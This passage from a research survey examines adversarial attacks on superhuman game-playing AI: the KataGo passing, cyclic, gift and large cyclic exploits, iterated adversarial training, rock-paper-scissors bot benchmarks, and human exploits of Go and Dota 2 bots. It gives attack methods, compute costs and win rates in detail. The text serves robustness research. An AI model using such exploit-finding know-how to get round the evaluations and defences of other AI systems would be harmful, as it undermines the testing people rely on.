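The adversary's tree search samples KataGo's replies from the move probabilities given by KataGo's own network, so it favors traps that the network is likely to miss. Suppose a move wins if the opponent misses a threat and loses if the opponent answers it, and KataGo's network misses the threat 95% of the time. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply, so it rejects the move once it finds the answer to the threat. The adversarial search values the move at about 0.95, which is correct against KataGo without search.

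If KataGo searches, it may find the threat, so this prediction is too optimistic. The adversary could instead run KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. But with 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that would take about 2.5 million network evaluations per move. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler prediction, even against KataGo at 10 million visits.

The adversary trains against the curriculum of ever stronger KataGo versions described earlier. As in KataGo's own training, its network also learns to predict such things as which player will own each point at the end of the game. It can learn this even from games it loses.

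### Winning by passing

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search. Its curriculum ran through six checkpoints, the earliest from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest network. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s, 0.13% of the computation used to train that network.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and leaves a few stray stones in KataGo's area. Both players then pass, which ends the game. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated after its last move that it had more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and it predicted an average lead of 135 points. KataGo lost by an average of 86 points.

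The difference comes from the scoring rules. Under the computer rules used in these games, an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to neither player. The stray stones therefore keep most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full. Gleave and colleagues (2023) report that some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, because two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won.

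Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. KataGo's developers varied the rules during self-play and gave the network the current rules as input, and these games used the most common of those rules. So the exploit is real, but it is weak evidence about KataGo's skill at Go as people play it.

The exploit was also easy to stop. When KataGo used just 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and by 32 visits the exploit no longer worked. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that prevents KataGo from passing while further moves could still matter. The patched program won all 1,000 of its games against the adversary. It was almost as strong as the original KataGo, winning about 46% of the games between them, a loss of roughly 30 Elo points.

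### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program. This time the curriculum began with a very early and much smaller KataGo network. After training against eleven networks without search, the adversary faced the strongest one with search, starting at 2 visits per move and doubling up to 131,072.

The resulting adversary uses a strategy called the cyclic attack. In one game analysed by a Go expert on the team, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. On move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded this group with stones that eventually formed a closed ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring.

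Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the ring and won. In these games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network misjudges rings because it counts the same liberties several times. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and a group with none left is captured. He thinks information travels around the ring inside the network, and the network can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. Wang and colleagues found positions in which changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring but hardly affects the real situation, yet many KataGo networks evaluate the board very differently after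 the change. This resembles the poker programs' trouble with buckets, since the network seems to treat a doomed ring like a safe group.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
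| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two matches were short, so the true win rate in the final row could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game. Given a billion visits to find a correct move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

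The adversary can also beat programs it wasn't trained against. Without further training, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that Wang and colleagues expect to be superhuman. These win rates are too low to set a useful bound on either program's exploitability, but even the best humans almost never beat programs at that level. People have since played the attack themselves, with better results.

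### What the attack cost

The cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest network took at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most 14% as much compute. Most of the adversary's compute was used to choose KataGo's moves, because training against a victim that searches deeply means running its search in every game. The adversary trained on only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million.

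Less training would have produced an adversary nearly as good. Against the patched program at 4,096 visits, a checkpoint trained for 750 GPU-days (4.7% of KataGo's training compute) won 64.6% of its games, and one trained for 1,206 GPU-days (7.6%) won 94%.

Training the cyclic adversary still took a lot of compute in absolute terms. An early version of KataGo beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which were already superhuman, after 513 GPU-days of training, and the adversary used more than four times as much. With that much compute, an attacker could have trained an excellent Go player, though probably not one that could beat the later, much more heavily trained KataGo. The adversary plays terrible Go despite all this training, which shows how specialized it is.

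In the matches where KataGo played without search, the adversary also used 600 visits per move to KataGo's one. Under the definition of training-compute robustness given earlier, an attacker isn't allowed that advantage. The results with KataGo at 4,096 visits or more are therefore more important, because KataGo used more computation per move than the adversary in those matches.

### One player with two ratings

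By the Elo formula, a player that wins 97.3% of its games is 400 · log10(0.973/0.027) = 623 points stronger than its opponent. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's human-scale rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, and it should be higher with 4,096. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a rating above 5,100. That is almost 1,300 points above the best human's rating at the time, so the best human should beat the adversary about once in 1,570 games.

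A member of the research team who was a Go novice beat the adversary with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

Both ratings are correct for the games they are based on. To see how much a rating depends on the opponents, suppose a pool contains KataGo, rated 4,500, and a hypothetical club player, rated 1,000, who beats the adversary 95% of the time. The adversary's win rate against KataGo is the measured one. A player's rating settles where their average score equals the average the formula predicts.

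| Share of games against KataGo | Adversary's average score | Adversary's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 490 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1,150 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 4,380 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 5,120 |

Increasing KataGo's share of the games from 40% to 60% raises the adversary's rating from 1,150 to 4,380, although its play is the same. Neither rating predicts its results. At 1,150 it should practically never beat KataGo, and at 4,380 it should practically never lose to the club player.

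The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and human novices beat the adversary. This cycle suggests that the adversary wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing better Go. The game records show that the weakness is KataGo's failure to detect when a ring of its stones is in danger, which amateurs notice.

The human games weren't an entirely fair test, because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the humans' replies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that a better model of human play would help the adversary much. The attack often fails to carry over even from one KataGo checkpoint to another.

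An exploit doesn't have to produce such a triangle. A strong human player who learned the cyclic attack could beat both KataGo and amateurs. Showing that this player's wins over KataGo came from an exploit would require removing the suspected weakness and seeing whether the wins stopped. Wang and colleagues did this for the passing attack with their patch, and Gleave and colleagues did something similar when they blinded the runner.

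### Lower bounds and failed searches

A 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.473, where the maximum is 0.5. At 10 million visits, the adversary's 72% win rate gives a lower bound of only 0.22. The drop doesn't show that more search made KataGo less exploitable, because a better adversary might still win every game. This adversary had never trained against an opponent using more than 131,072 visits.

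In small games, researchers can measure how far a trained adversary falls short of the true best response. Timbers and colleagues tested their adversary in Leduc poker and Liar's dice, where the exact best response is known, and it won between 86% and 97% of what that response would win. In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, it won only 69% of the possible amount from a player that always calls, even though such a player is about as simple as an opponent can be.

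A search can also fail completely against a weak program. Timbers and colleagues trained their adversary against several checkpoints of a chess program. It learned to exploit the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps but none of those from 100,000 steps or later. The later checkpoints were still far from perfect, as even the full program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, one of its reduced-strength settings. Timbers and colleagues think their adversary never beat the later checkpoints by chance and so had no wins to learn from.

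The attack on KataGo could have ended the same way. The passing adversary was harmless once KataGo used 32 visits per move, and someone who stopped there might have concluded that a little search makes KataGo safe. The second adversary also struggled against search at first. After 220 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games at 4,096 visits. It was then using a different trick, surrounding large groups with stones that KataGo could capture at any moment, and moderate search was enough to defeat it.

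The adversary was mostly playing the cyclic attack by 270 million steps, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues think its early traps closed too quickly, with KataGo's fatal mistake coming only a move or two before the capture, so KataGo could find the capture by searching. The adversary began to win consistently after it learned to set traps that took longer to close. By the time it was winning 64.6% of games at 4,096 visits, training had used 750 GPU-days. An attacker with a smaller budget would have reported that the attack failed.

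The weaknesses a search finds also depend on its starting point. When Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched program, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, it found a weakness that the patch had created. In some positions, the player who moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. The patch didn't allow that, so KataGo had to give up the stones. Tseng and colleagues, who attacked KataGo networks with later defences, likewise attribute some of their adversaries' poor results to training that got stuck rather than to more robust victims.

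## Strength and vulnerability measured on the same agents

To learn whether a program became easier or harder to exploit as its rating rose, researchers have to measure strength and vulnerability in several versions, not just attack the finished one. Tseng and colleagues did this for two Go programs they trained themselves, for KataGo networks from 2022 to 2024, and for a KataGo network they trained to resist attacks.

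### Two Go programs followed through training

KataGo uses a convolutional neural network. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. David Wu's explanation of the cyclic weakness depends on information travelling around the ring from point to point in this way. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and can combine information from any two of them in a single layer. As a control, they trained a convolutional program with the same settings.

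The vision transformer learned entirely from self-play. It grew from 4 layers to 8 and then 16, and each larger network first trained on games the smaller ones had played. At 65,536 visits per move, its estimated human-scale rating was 3,974, above the human record of 3,877 at the time. A faster, slightly weaker version won two of its three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed it too, until the developer added positions from that opening to the training games.

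Tseng and colleagues then played the original cyclic adversary against checkpoints of both programs, both without search and with 256 visits per move, and compared its win rate with each checkpoint's Elo rating. In both programs, checkpoints with more training had higher ratings but lost to the adversary more often. The vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away.

Vulnerability dropped briefly whenever a larger transformer replaced the previous network, because the new network started with random weights. It then rose quickly while the new network was learning from its predecessors' games, so the new network acquired the weakness before it had played any games of its own.

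These curves show one fixed adversary's win rate, not exploitability. The early checkpoints seldom lost to this adversary, but they would have lost to almost any strong program. At 256 visits, the reported gains from the last 4-layer network to the finished transformer total about 743 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the finished transformer would win 98.6% of games between them, which would put the 4-layer network's exploitability at 0.486 or more. That is close to the maximum, so later training can't have made the worst case much worse, but the program did begin losing to an opponent that plays Go very badly.

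The choice of adversary also affects the result. The original adversary had never trained against either program, but it had trained against strong KataGo networks. Perhaps a self-play program starts making KataGo's mistakes only as it approaches KataGo's strength. The early checkpoints may have had other weaknesses that a different adversary would have found.

The original adversary also rarely beat the finished transformer once the transformer searched, winning 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A version trained further against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits. This version also beat the convolutional control easily, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers.

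The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that gaining hundreds of Elo points didn't remove a weakness amateurs can avoid, and that the weakness grew while the rating rose.

Changing the architecture may help a little. The convolutional control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that transformers may be marginally more robust. They also cite *ResTNet* (2024), which combined convolutional and transformer layers. Its network still got some cyclic positions wrong, but it handled them better than a convolutional network of similar size and was also stronger, which suggests that strength and robustness can improve together.

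The transformer's misjudgement was still severe. In one position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered this estimate to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the original position correctly.

### KataGo's later networks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions modelled on the cyclic attack. As Go players found other versions of the attack online, he added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary eventually stopped winning.

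The networks were also getting stronger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, with only 64 visits per move, the December 2023 network is rated 3,951 and the May 2024 network 3,967, both above the human record. They trained new adversaries against these two networks. Wang and colleagues had already attacked the earlier networks.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's |
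|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The original adversary's share is 10% here, not the 14% given earlier, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

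At 4,096 visits, the adversaries' win rate falls from 97% to 47% and then rises to 75%. Each network faced a different adversary, so this does not show that KataGo became more robust and then less so. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network also did better than its predecessor against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games instead of 27%. Its training also ended while its win rate was still rising, because games against a deeply searching KataGo take so much computation. The table does show that every network, however highly rated, had a weakness that an adversary could find with less than a seventh of KataGo's own training compute.

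The gift attack, which was new, exploits superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones and plays as if it could capture one in return. Superko forbids that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids. Even without the rule, the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo.

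KataGo searched fewer positions at 512 visits than the adversary did at 600. But about half of the adversary's visits used its own much smaller network, so its search took roughly as much computation as 300 KataGo visits. Without any search, the gift adversary and two others like it still won between 13% and 29% of games against opponents at 512 visits. The gift attack became much less effective when KataGo used more than 1,024 visits.

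In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of its 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the older adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, producing the large cyclic attack in the table, named for the size of its rings. The adversary's entire training took 9% as much compute as KataGo's. Someone who already had the older adversary would need only about 0.7% as much.

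A person can also carry out these attacks without any training compute. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the large cyclic attack. He had no help from a computer during the game.

KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't test them because that would have required changes to their modified version of KataGo, so their results don't show whether KataGo's current networks have the same weakness. A higher rating is no reason to assume the weakness is gone, since the rating also rose from December 2023 to May 2024 and a new adversary still won most of its games.

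### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Cyclic positions made up only a tiny part of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tested whether concentrating training on attacks would make a program robust. They started with the June 2022 network and ran nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. During KataGo's turn to train, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play games that maintained its general skill.

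With 256 visits per move, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against, and it kept its defences against all the earlier ones. But the next adversary always found a new variation on the ring, with a different size, location or group of stones inside. KataGo's network apparently didn't learn the general idea, although human players see these variations as the same trick and the same defence works against all of them.

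Progress from round to round was uneven. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The adversary from round nine trained for longer and beat every version, including those that had seemed robust.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played against the intermediate versions. One, the atari adversary, leaves many of its stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. The other, the stalling adversary, starts its games by passing several times. Both use cyclic attacks. The table shows how the final version of KataGo did against these two adversaries, the round-nine adversary, and the original network.

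| Opponent of the final version | Final version's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's compute as a share of the final version's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo (June 2022) | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |
| Round-nine adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Round-nine adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
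| Stalling adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The training made KataGo much harder to beat when it searched deeply. Wang and colleagues' adversary needed 1,206 GPU-days to win 94% of games at 4,096 visits against the patched KataGo. The atari adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days and won only 4% at that setting. The training helped little when KataGo searched less. The atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network.

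The round-nine adversary succeeded at 65,536 visits even though it had trained only against KataGo at 512 visits or fewer. It also won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having played that network before. That network had trained on hand-picked positions instead of games against adversaries, but the same attack still worked against it.

### Giving up rating for robustness

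At 4,096 visits, the final version's estimated rating is 5,017, which is 107 points below the original network's. It is still more than 1,100 points above the human record, so the drop would hardly matter to a human opponent. But a developer choosing networks by rating would keep the original. To pass a gating match, the final version would need to win about 55% of its games, and it wins only 34%.

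The more robust network looks better on strict exploitability, though the comparison is between lower bounds. At 4,096 visits, the original network's exploitability is at least 0.47. The final version's worst known result at that setting is against an ordinary strong player, the original KataGo, to which it loses 66% of games, so its exploitability is at least 0.16. The round-nine adversary beat it slightly less often but needed a third as much training compute, so training-compute robustness is a more useful measure here than win rate alone.

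Tseng and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game like Go, there is no fundamental conflict between playing well on average and withstanding attacks, so the loss of 107 points doesn't mean that robustness must reduce strength.

In preliminary experiments, Tseng and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of self-play games and games against the adversary, with self-play making up 25% to 99% of the data. At 80% or less, the network often became much weaker against a copy of the original. At 95% or more, it learned to resist the adversary more slowly. They settled on about 90%. They also turned off several features of KataGo's usual training to keep the experiment simple, which may account for some of the lost rating. KataGo's main training run used far fewer attack positions, and its networks kept getting stronger, but their resistance to new attacks remained limited.

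### Forty-three bots playing rock-paper-scissors

Adversaries for Go take so much computation to train that each experiment covers only a few programs. Repeated rock-paper-scissors is a much smaller game, so researchers can score many agents on both average and worst-case results. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses matches of 1,000 throws, with one point for each throw won and minus one for each throw lost. The opponents are 43 bots from programming competitions held around 2000.

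Random throwing in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average. To win, an agent has to find patterns in an opponent's throws and respond to them, but its responses form a pattern that another opponent can exploit. Lanctot and colleagues report each agent's average winnings per match against all 43 bots, and the most that any one bot wins from the agent. The average depends on which bots are in the pool, as a rating does.

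| Agent | Average winnings | Worst loss to any bot |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (competition winner) | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (trained on the bots and a copy of itself) | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder (competition winner) | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott (competition entrant) | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla (language model) | 201 | 46 |
| Shofar (competition entrant) | 152 | 17 |
| Random throws | 0 | 9 |
| R-NaD (equilibrium-seeking self-play) | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 |

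The two competition winners do very well on both measures, so strong average results don't always come with serious weaknesses. Phasenbott earns more than Shofar on average, but its worst loss is more than six times as large. Random throwing should have a worst loss of zero, but its measured worst loss is 9 because the worst of 43 noisy averages is usually a little too high.

One family of learning algorithms shows that raising average winnings can also increase the worst loss. Like the poker solvers described earlier, these algorithms shift towards the choices that would have done better so far. One version, RM+, won 60 points per match and had a worst loss of 26 when it had no memory of earlier throws. When it kept separate records for each possible outcome of the previous throw, its winnings rose to 170 and its worst loss to 64. Keeping records for the previous two throws added only about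 5 points to its winnings but nearly doubled its worst loss to 122.

The same algorithm was much less vulnerable when it chose among simple rules, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last throw, instead of choosing a throw directly. It won 158 points, and its worst loss was only 18.

Longer memory had the opposite effect on Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, when it trained against another copy of the algorithm. With a memory of one throw, it lost 531 points on average and 995 at worst. With ten throws, it roughly broke even on average and lost 9 at worst. A ten-throw memory covers about 3.5 billion possible situations, so the agent presumably saw most of them too rarely to learn much and played almost at random.

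The worst loss in this benchmark is a maximum over a small pool of opponents, so it can be far below true exploitability. Chinchilla's program uses the language model to predict the opponent's next throw and always plays whatever beats the prediction. An opponent with a copy of the model could work out each throw in advance and win all 1,000, so the program's true exploitability is 1,000 points, though none of the 43 bots won more than about 46 against it. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms to exploit each of the bots, the best algorithm won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best bot in the pool.

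The averages depend just as much on the pool. A learning agent that trained on all 43 bots won about 220 points per match. When it trained on 33 and played only the other 10, it won 120 to 130. PopRL had also trained on the bots against which it won 258 points.

AlphaStar's training for StarCraft II had a similar aim. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the agent first learned to imitate human games. Reinforcement learning then maximized its win rate against a mixture of opponents, which trained it towards a best response to that mixture. With a good mixture, many weaknesses lower the agent's win rate, but the objective is still an average over chosen opponents.

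### Liar's Poker, where vulnerability fell

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found that their agent, Solly, became harder to exploit the longer it trained by self-play. Solly plays a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands or challenging the last bid. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can make one higher bid or have the hands revealed. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays each of them one unit if it wasn't.

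In the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained new adversaries against checkpoints of Solly from different points in training. Each adversary played against two frozen copies of Solly. The adversaries won about 1.0 unit per round against a checkpoint from 10,000 steps into training, and about 0.25 against much later checkpoints. Three copies of Solly playing each other would average 0, and an adversary that won every round with a correct bid would average 2. The adversaries did about equally well whether they bid first, second or third.

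Part of the difference from Go comes from how vulnerability was measured. Dewey and colleagues trained a new adversary for each checkpoint, while Tseng and colleagues played the same two adversaries against every checkpoint of their own programs. A new adversary can learn to punish whatever blunders an early checkpoint makes, so it will usually do very well against a near-beginner. The same would probably happen in Go. Timbers and colleagues found something like it in chess, where their adversary learned to beat an early checkpoint but none of the later ones. The success of newly trained adversaries can therefore fall across checkpoints while the success of one particular exploit rises.

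The training algorithm also differs. Solly learned with R-NaD, which in the table above was hard to exploit at rock-paper-scissors but won nothing from weak bots. At each stage, R-NaD penalizes the agent for moving away from a reference policy, which helps learning converge instead of cycling. The policy it converges to becomes the reference for the next stage. In two-player zero-sum games, R-NaD has strong theoretical guarantees of approaching an equilibrium. Those guarantees don't extend to three players, so the drop to 0.25 is an experimental result. AlphaZero-style training of a Go program has no comparable mechanism for preventing cycles.

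Liar's Poker is also far smaller than Go. Dewey and colleagues put the three-player version at about 10^17 states, while Go has about 10^172. A program can cover much more of a small game during training, which leaves fewer unfamiliar positions for an adversary to exploit. Tseng and colleagues' tests on smaller Go boards provide some evidence for this. The gift and cyclic attacks never worked below 11×11, and the atari attack needed at least 15×15. However, the adversaries had trained mostly on full-sized boards, so they may have lacked practice on small ones.

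Solly still hadn't reached an equilibrium. In the two-player game, an adversary won 56% of 1,000 hands against it, so its exploitability was 0.06 or somewhat more on the win-rate scale. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the adversary's edge is unlikely to be luck. Solly won 48% of 100 hands against experienced human players, close enough to even that the match revealed no weakness.

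Dewey and colleagues report no Elo ratings for the checkpoints. Their curve shows that vulnerability falls with training, but it's a reasonable guess, not a measured result, that vulnerability also falls as rating rises. The adversaries were also small networks trained for a million steps each. A network with four times as many units per layer did no better, so size probably wasn't the limit. But the cyclic attack on KataGo took hundreds of GPU-days to find, and a search this short would probably miss an equally well-hidden exploit.

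## Matches and public play against humans

Claims that a program is superhuman usually rest on matches against strong human players. A match may reveal more about the program's worst case than an Elo rating does, because people can study the program and look for weaknesses, which old checkpoints in a rating pool never do. How much a match reveals depends on whether the opponents are looking for weaknesses and how many tries they get.

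### Champion matches

ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. A program with an 83% chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row about one time in forty, so a 95% confidence interval for ELF's win rate against such players runs from 83% to 100%. For n games without a loss, the lower end of the interval is 0.025^(1/n).

Two more unbeaten records come from Dota 2, a video game in which two sides each defend a base. OpenAI Five, which controls a team of five, beat the reigning world champions, OG (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). An earlier OpenAI bot played one-on-one (OpenAI, 2017, *More on Dota 2*). Irpan (2019) mentions the longest streak, by Master, a version of AlphaGo.

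| Match | Record | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2–0 | 16% |
| OpenAI's one-on-one bot against the professional Arteezy | 10–0 | 69% |
| ELF OpenGo against four professionals | 20–0 | 83% |
| AlphaGo Master against professionals | 60–0 | 94% |

These intervals assume that every game is independent and played against the same kind of opponent. ELF's 20 games were against only four people, so the uncertainty about its results against professionals in general is greater than the formula implies. More games would narrow the interval, but it would still describe average results against people who mostly play well and try to win in the normal way.

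According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened the match with an unorthodox line-up meant to exploit OpenAI Five's perceived weaknesses. OG lost that game and the next, which ended the match. Two years earlier, the professional player Pajkatt had won one of three games against OpenAI's one-on-one bot by buying an unusual item early. The bot had never faced an opponent with that item so soon, and OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training.

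ELF OpenGo had a perfect record, but Wang and colleagues report that players outside their team have since beaten it with the cyclic attack, in which the program fails to protect a large ring of its stones from capture.

### Once people knew the attack

A trained adversary discovered the cyclic attack, but a person can learn it from the game records. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, learned it this way and then played without a computer's help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customized KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the KGS server. It was the strongest bot there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. The 95% interval for his win rate starts at 68%, so the bot's exploitability was very probably at least 0.18. His observed score gives an estimate of at least 0.43.

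He also gave the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game, and won each time. Wang and colleagues say that a professional given nine stones would have a virtually 100% win rate against any human or program, so ordinary Go skill can't explain the nine-stone win.

Pelrine followed the adversary's plan while holding enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring would decide the game. The same plan beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The trained adversary could query KataGo's network, but Pelrine couldn't query the bot's network in his KGS games, so carrying out the attack requires much less access than finding it did.

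KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it for analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Very little of those roughly three years of heavy use was a search for flaws, because people who analyse their games want to know the best moves. Someone trying the cyclic attack has to give up territory to set up a trap that a competent human would avoid, and keep going for perhaps a hundred moves. Anyone who checked the plan with KataGo would have concluded that it was hopeless, because KataGo evaluates the position wrongly until just before the capture.

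After the results came out, other players used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, SAI and Tencent's FineArt. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, KataGo's creator David Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Some exploits are much harder than others for a person to copy. Pelrine needed three attempts to beat KataGo's December 2023 network with the large cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues report that he needed more than 20 to win with the cyclic attack their adversary had developed against the same network, even though KataGo used only 512 visits per move. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring also served another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger.

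The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, worked for a human player only when KataGo didn't search. He tried it several times at 256 and 512 visits and failed, although the adversary won most of its games at 512. The attack requires KataGo to search that part of the board enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find the consequences. Tseng and colleagues think a person can't control this balance as precisely as the adversary does. Public play against humans could therefore continue for years without revealing this kind of weakness.

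### A thousand games on a public server

Tseng and colleagues also put their vision-transformer program on KGS, where it played 1,000 ranked games and reached ninth place. Bots hold most of the top places there, and this one ranked above several versions of KataGo and below others. Most of its ranked opponents were people, who usually took one to six handicap stones. Strong professionals rarely play on KGS, so the result mainly shows that the program was much better than strong amateurs.

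Pelrine beat the same version, also at 65,536 visits per move, with a cyclic attack that was easier to carry out than any he tried on KataGo's December 2023 network. So a program could reach ninth place over 1,000 games despite a weakness that a prepared amateur could exploit.

The server had few professionals, so the team paid two to play. Yilun Yang (7 dan) had 90 minutes plus overtime and lost. Ryan Li (4 dan) played two faster games. In the first, he chose the Flying Dagger opening, and the program misplayed it, fell behind and never caught up. Li avoided that opening in the second game at the team's request, and the program won.

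The final score of 2–1 therefore depends partly on that agreement. Setting aside one known flaw is reasonable when estimating how well the program plays in general, but its worst case depends on the opening Li gave up. If he could have won 80% of games by repeating that opening, the program's exploitability would be at least 0.3, however well it played otherwise. One game isn't enough to establish whether he could, but it does show that a professional can sometimes expose a serious weakness with ordinary opening knowledge, without studying an adversary first.

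### Dota 2 and the open challenge

OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot improved quickly during 2017. OpenAI rated versions of the bot from games against each other using TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo, and the ratings rose almost in a straight line. In August the bot beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, six games to none, and he called it unbeatable.

OpenAI then set the bot up at a tournament and let people try to beat it "by any means possible". Players played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. One was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers that attack each base into chasing the player around the map, until dozens had joined in and the bot eventually lost its tower. Another was to buy two items that made the player faster than the bot at the start, get a quick kill and use that lead to kill the bot again. The third was to land several well-aimed attacks in the opening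 moments, which took so much skill that it was closer to outplaying the bot. The first two were tricks, and they worked even though the bot's rating had risen steadily and it had just beaten the best players in the world.

OpenAI Five, the five-player successor, was much harder to exploit. It trained mostly against its latest version but played 20% of its games against older ones. OpenAI also randomized the training conditions to prepare it for unfamiliar situations. According to OpenAI (2019), the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost at the world championship the year before. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days in April 2019, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena, to find out how exploitable it was.

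Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. In 3,140 of the program's 7,215 wins, the humans abandoned the game, sometimes right after the two sides had chosen their characters. Excluding those games, which hardly tested the program, its record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

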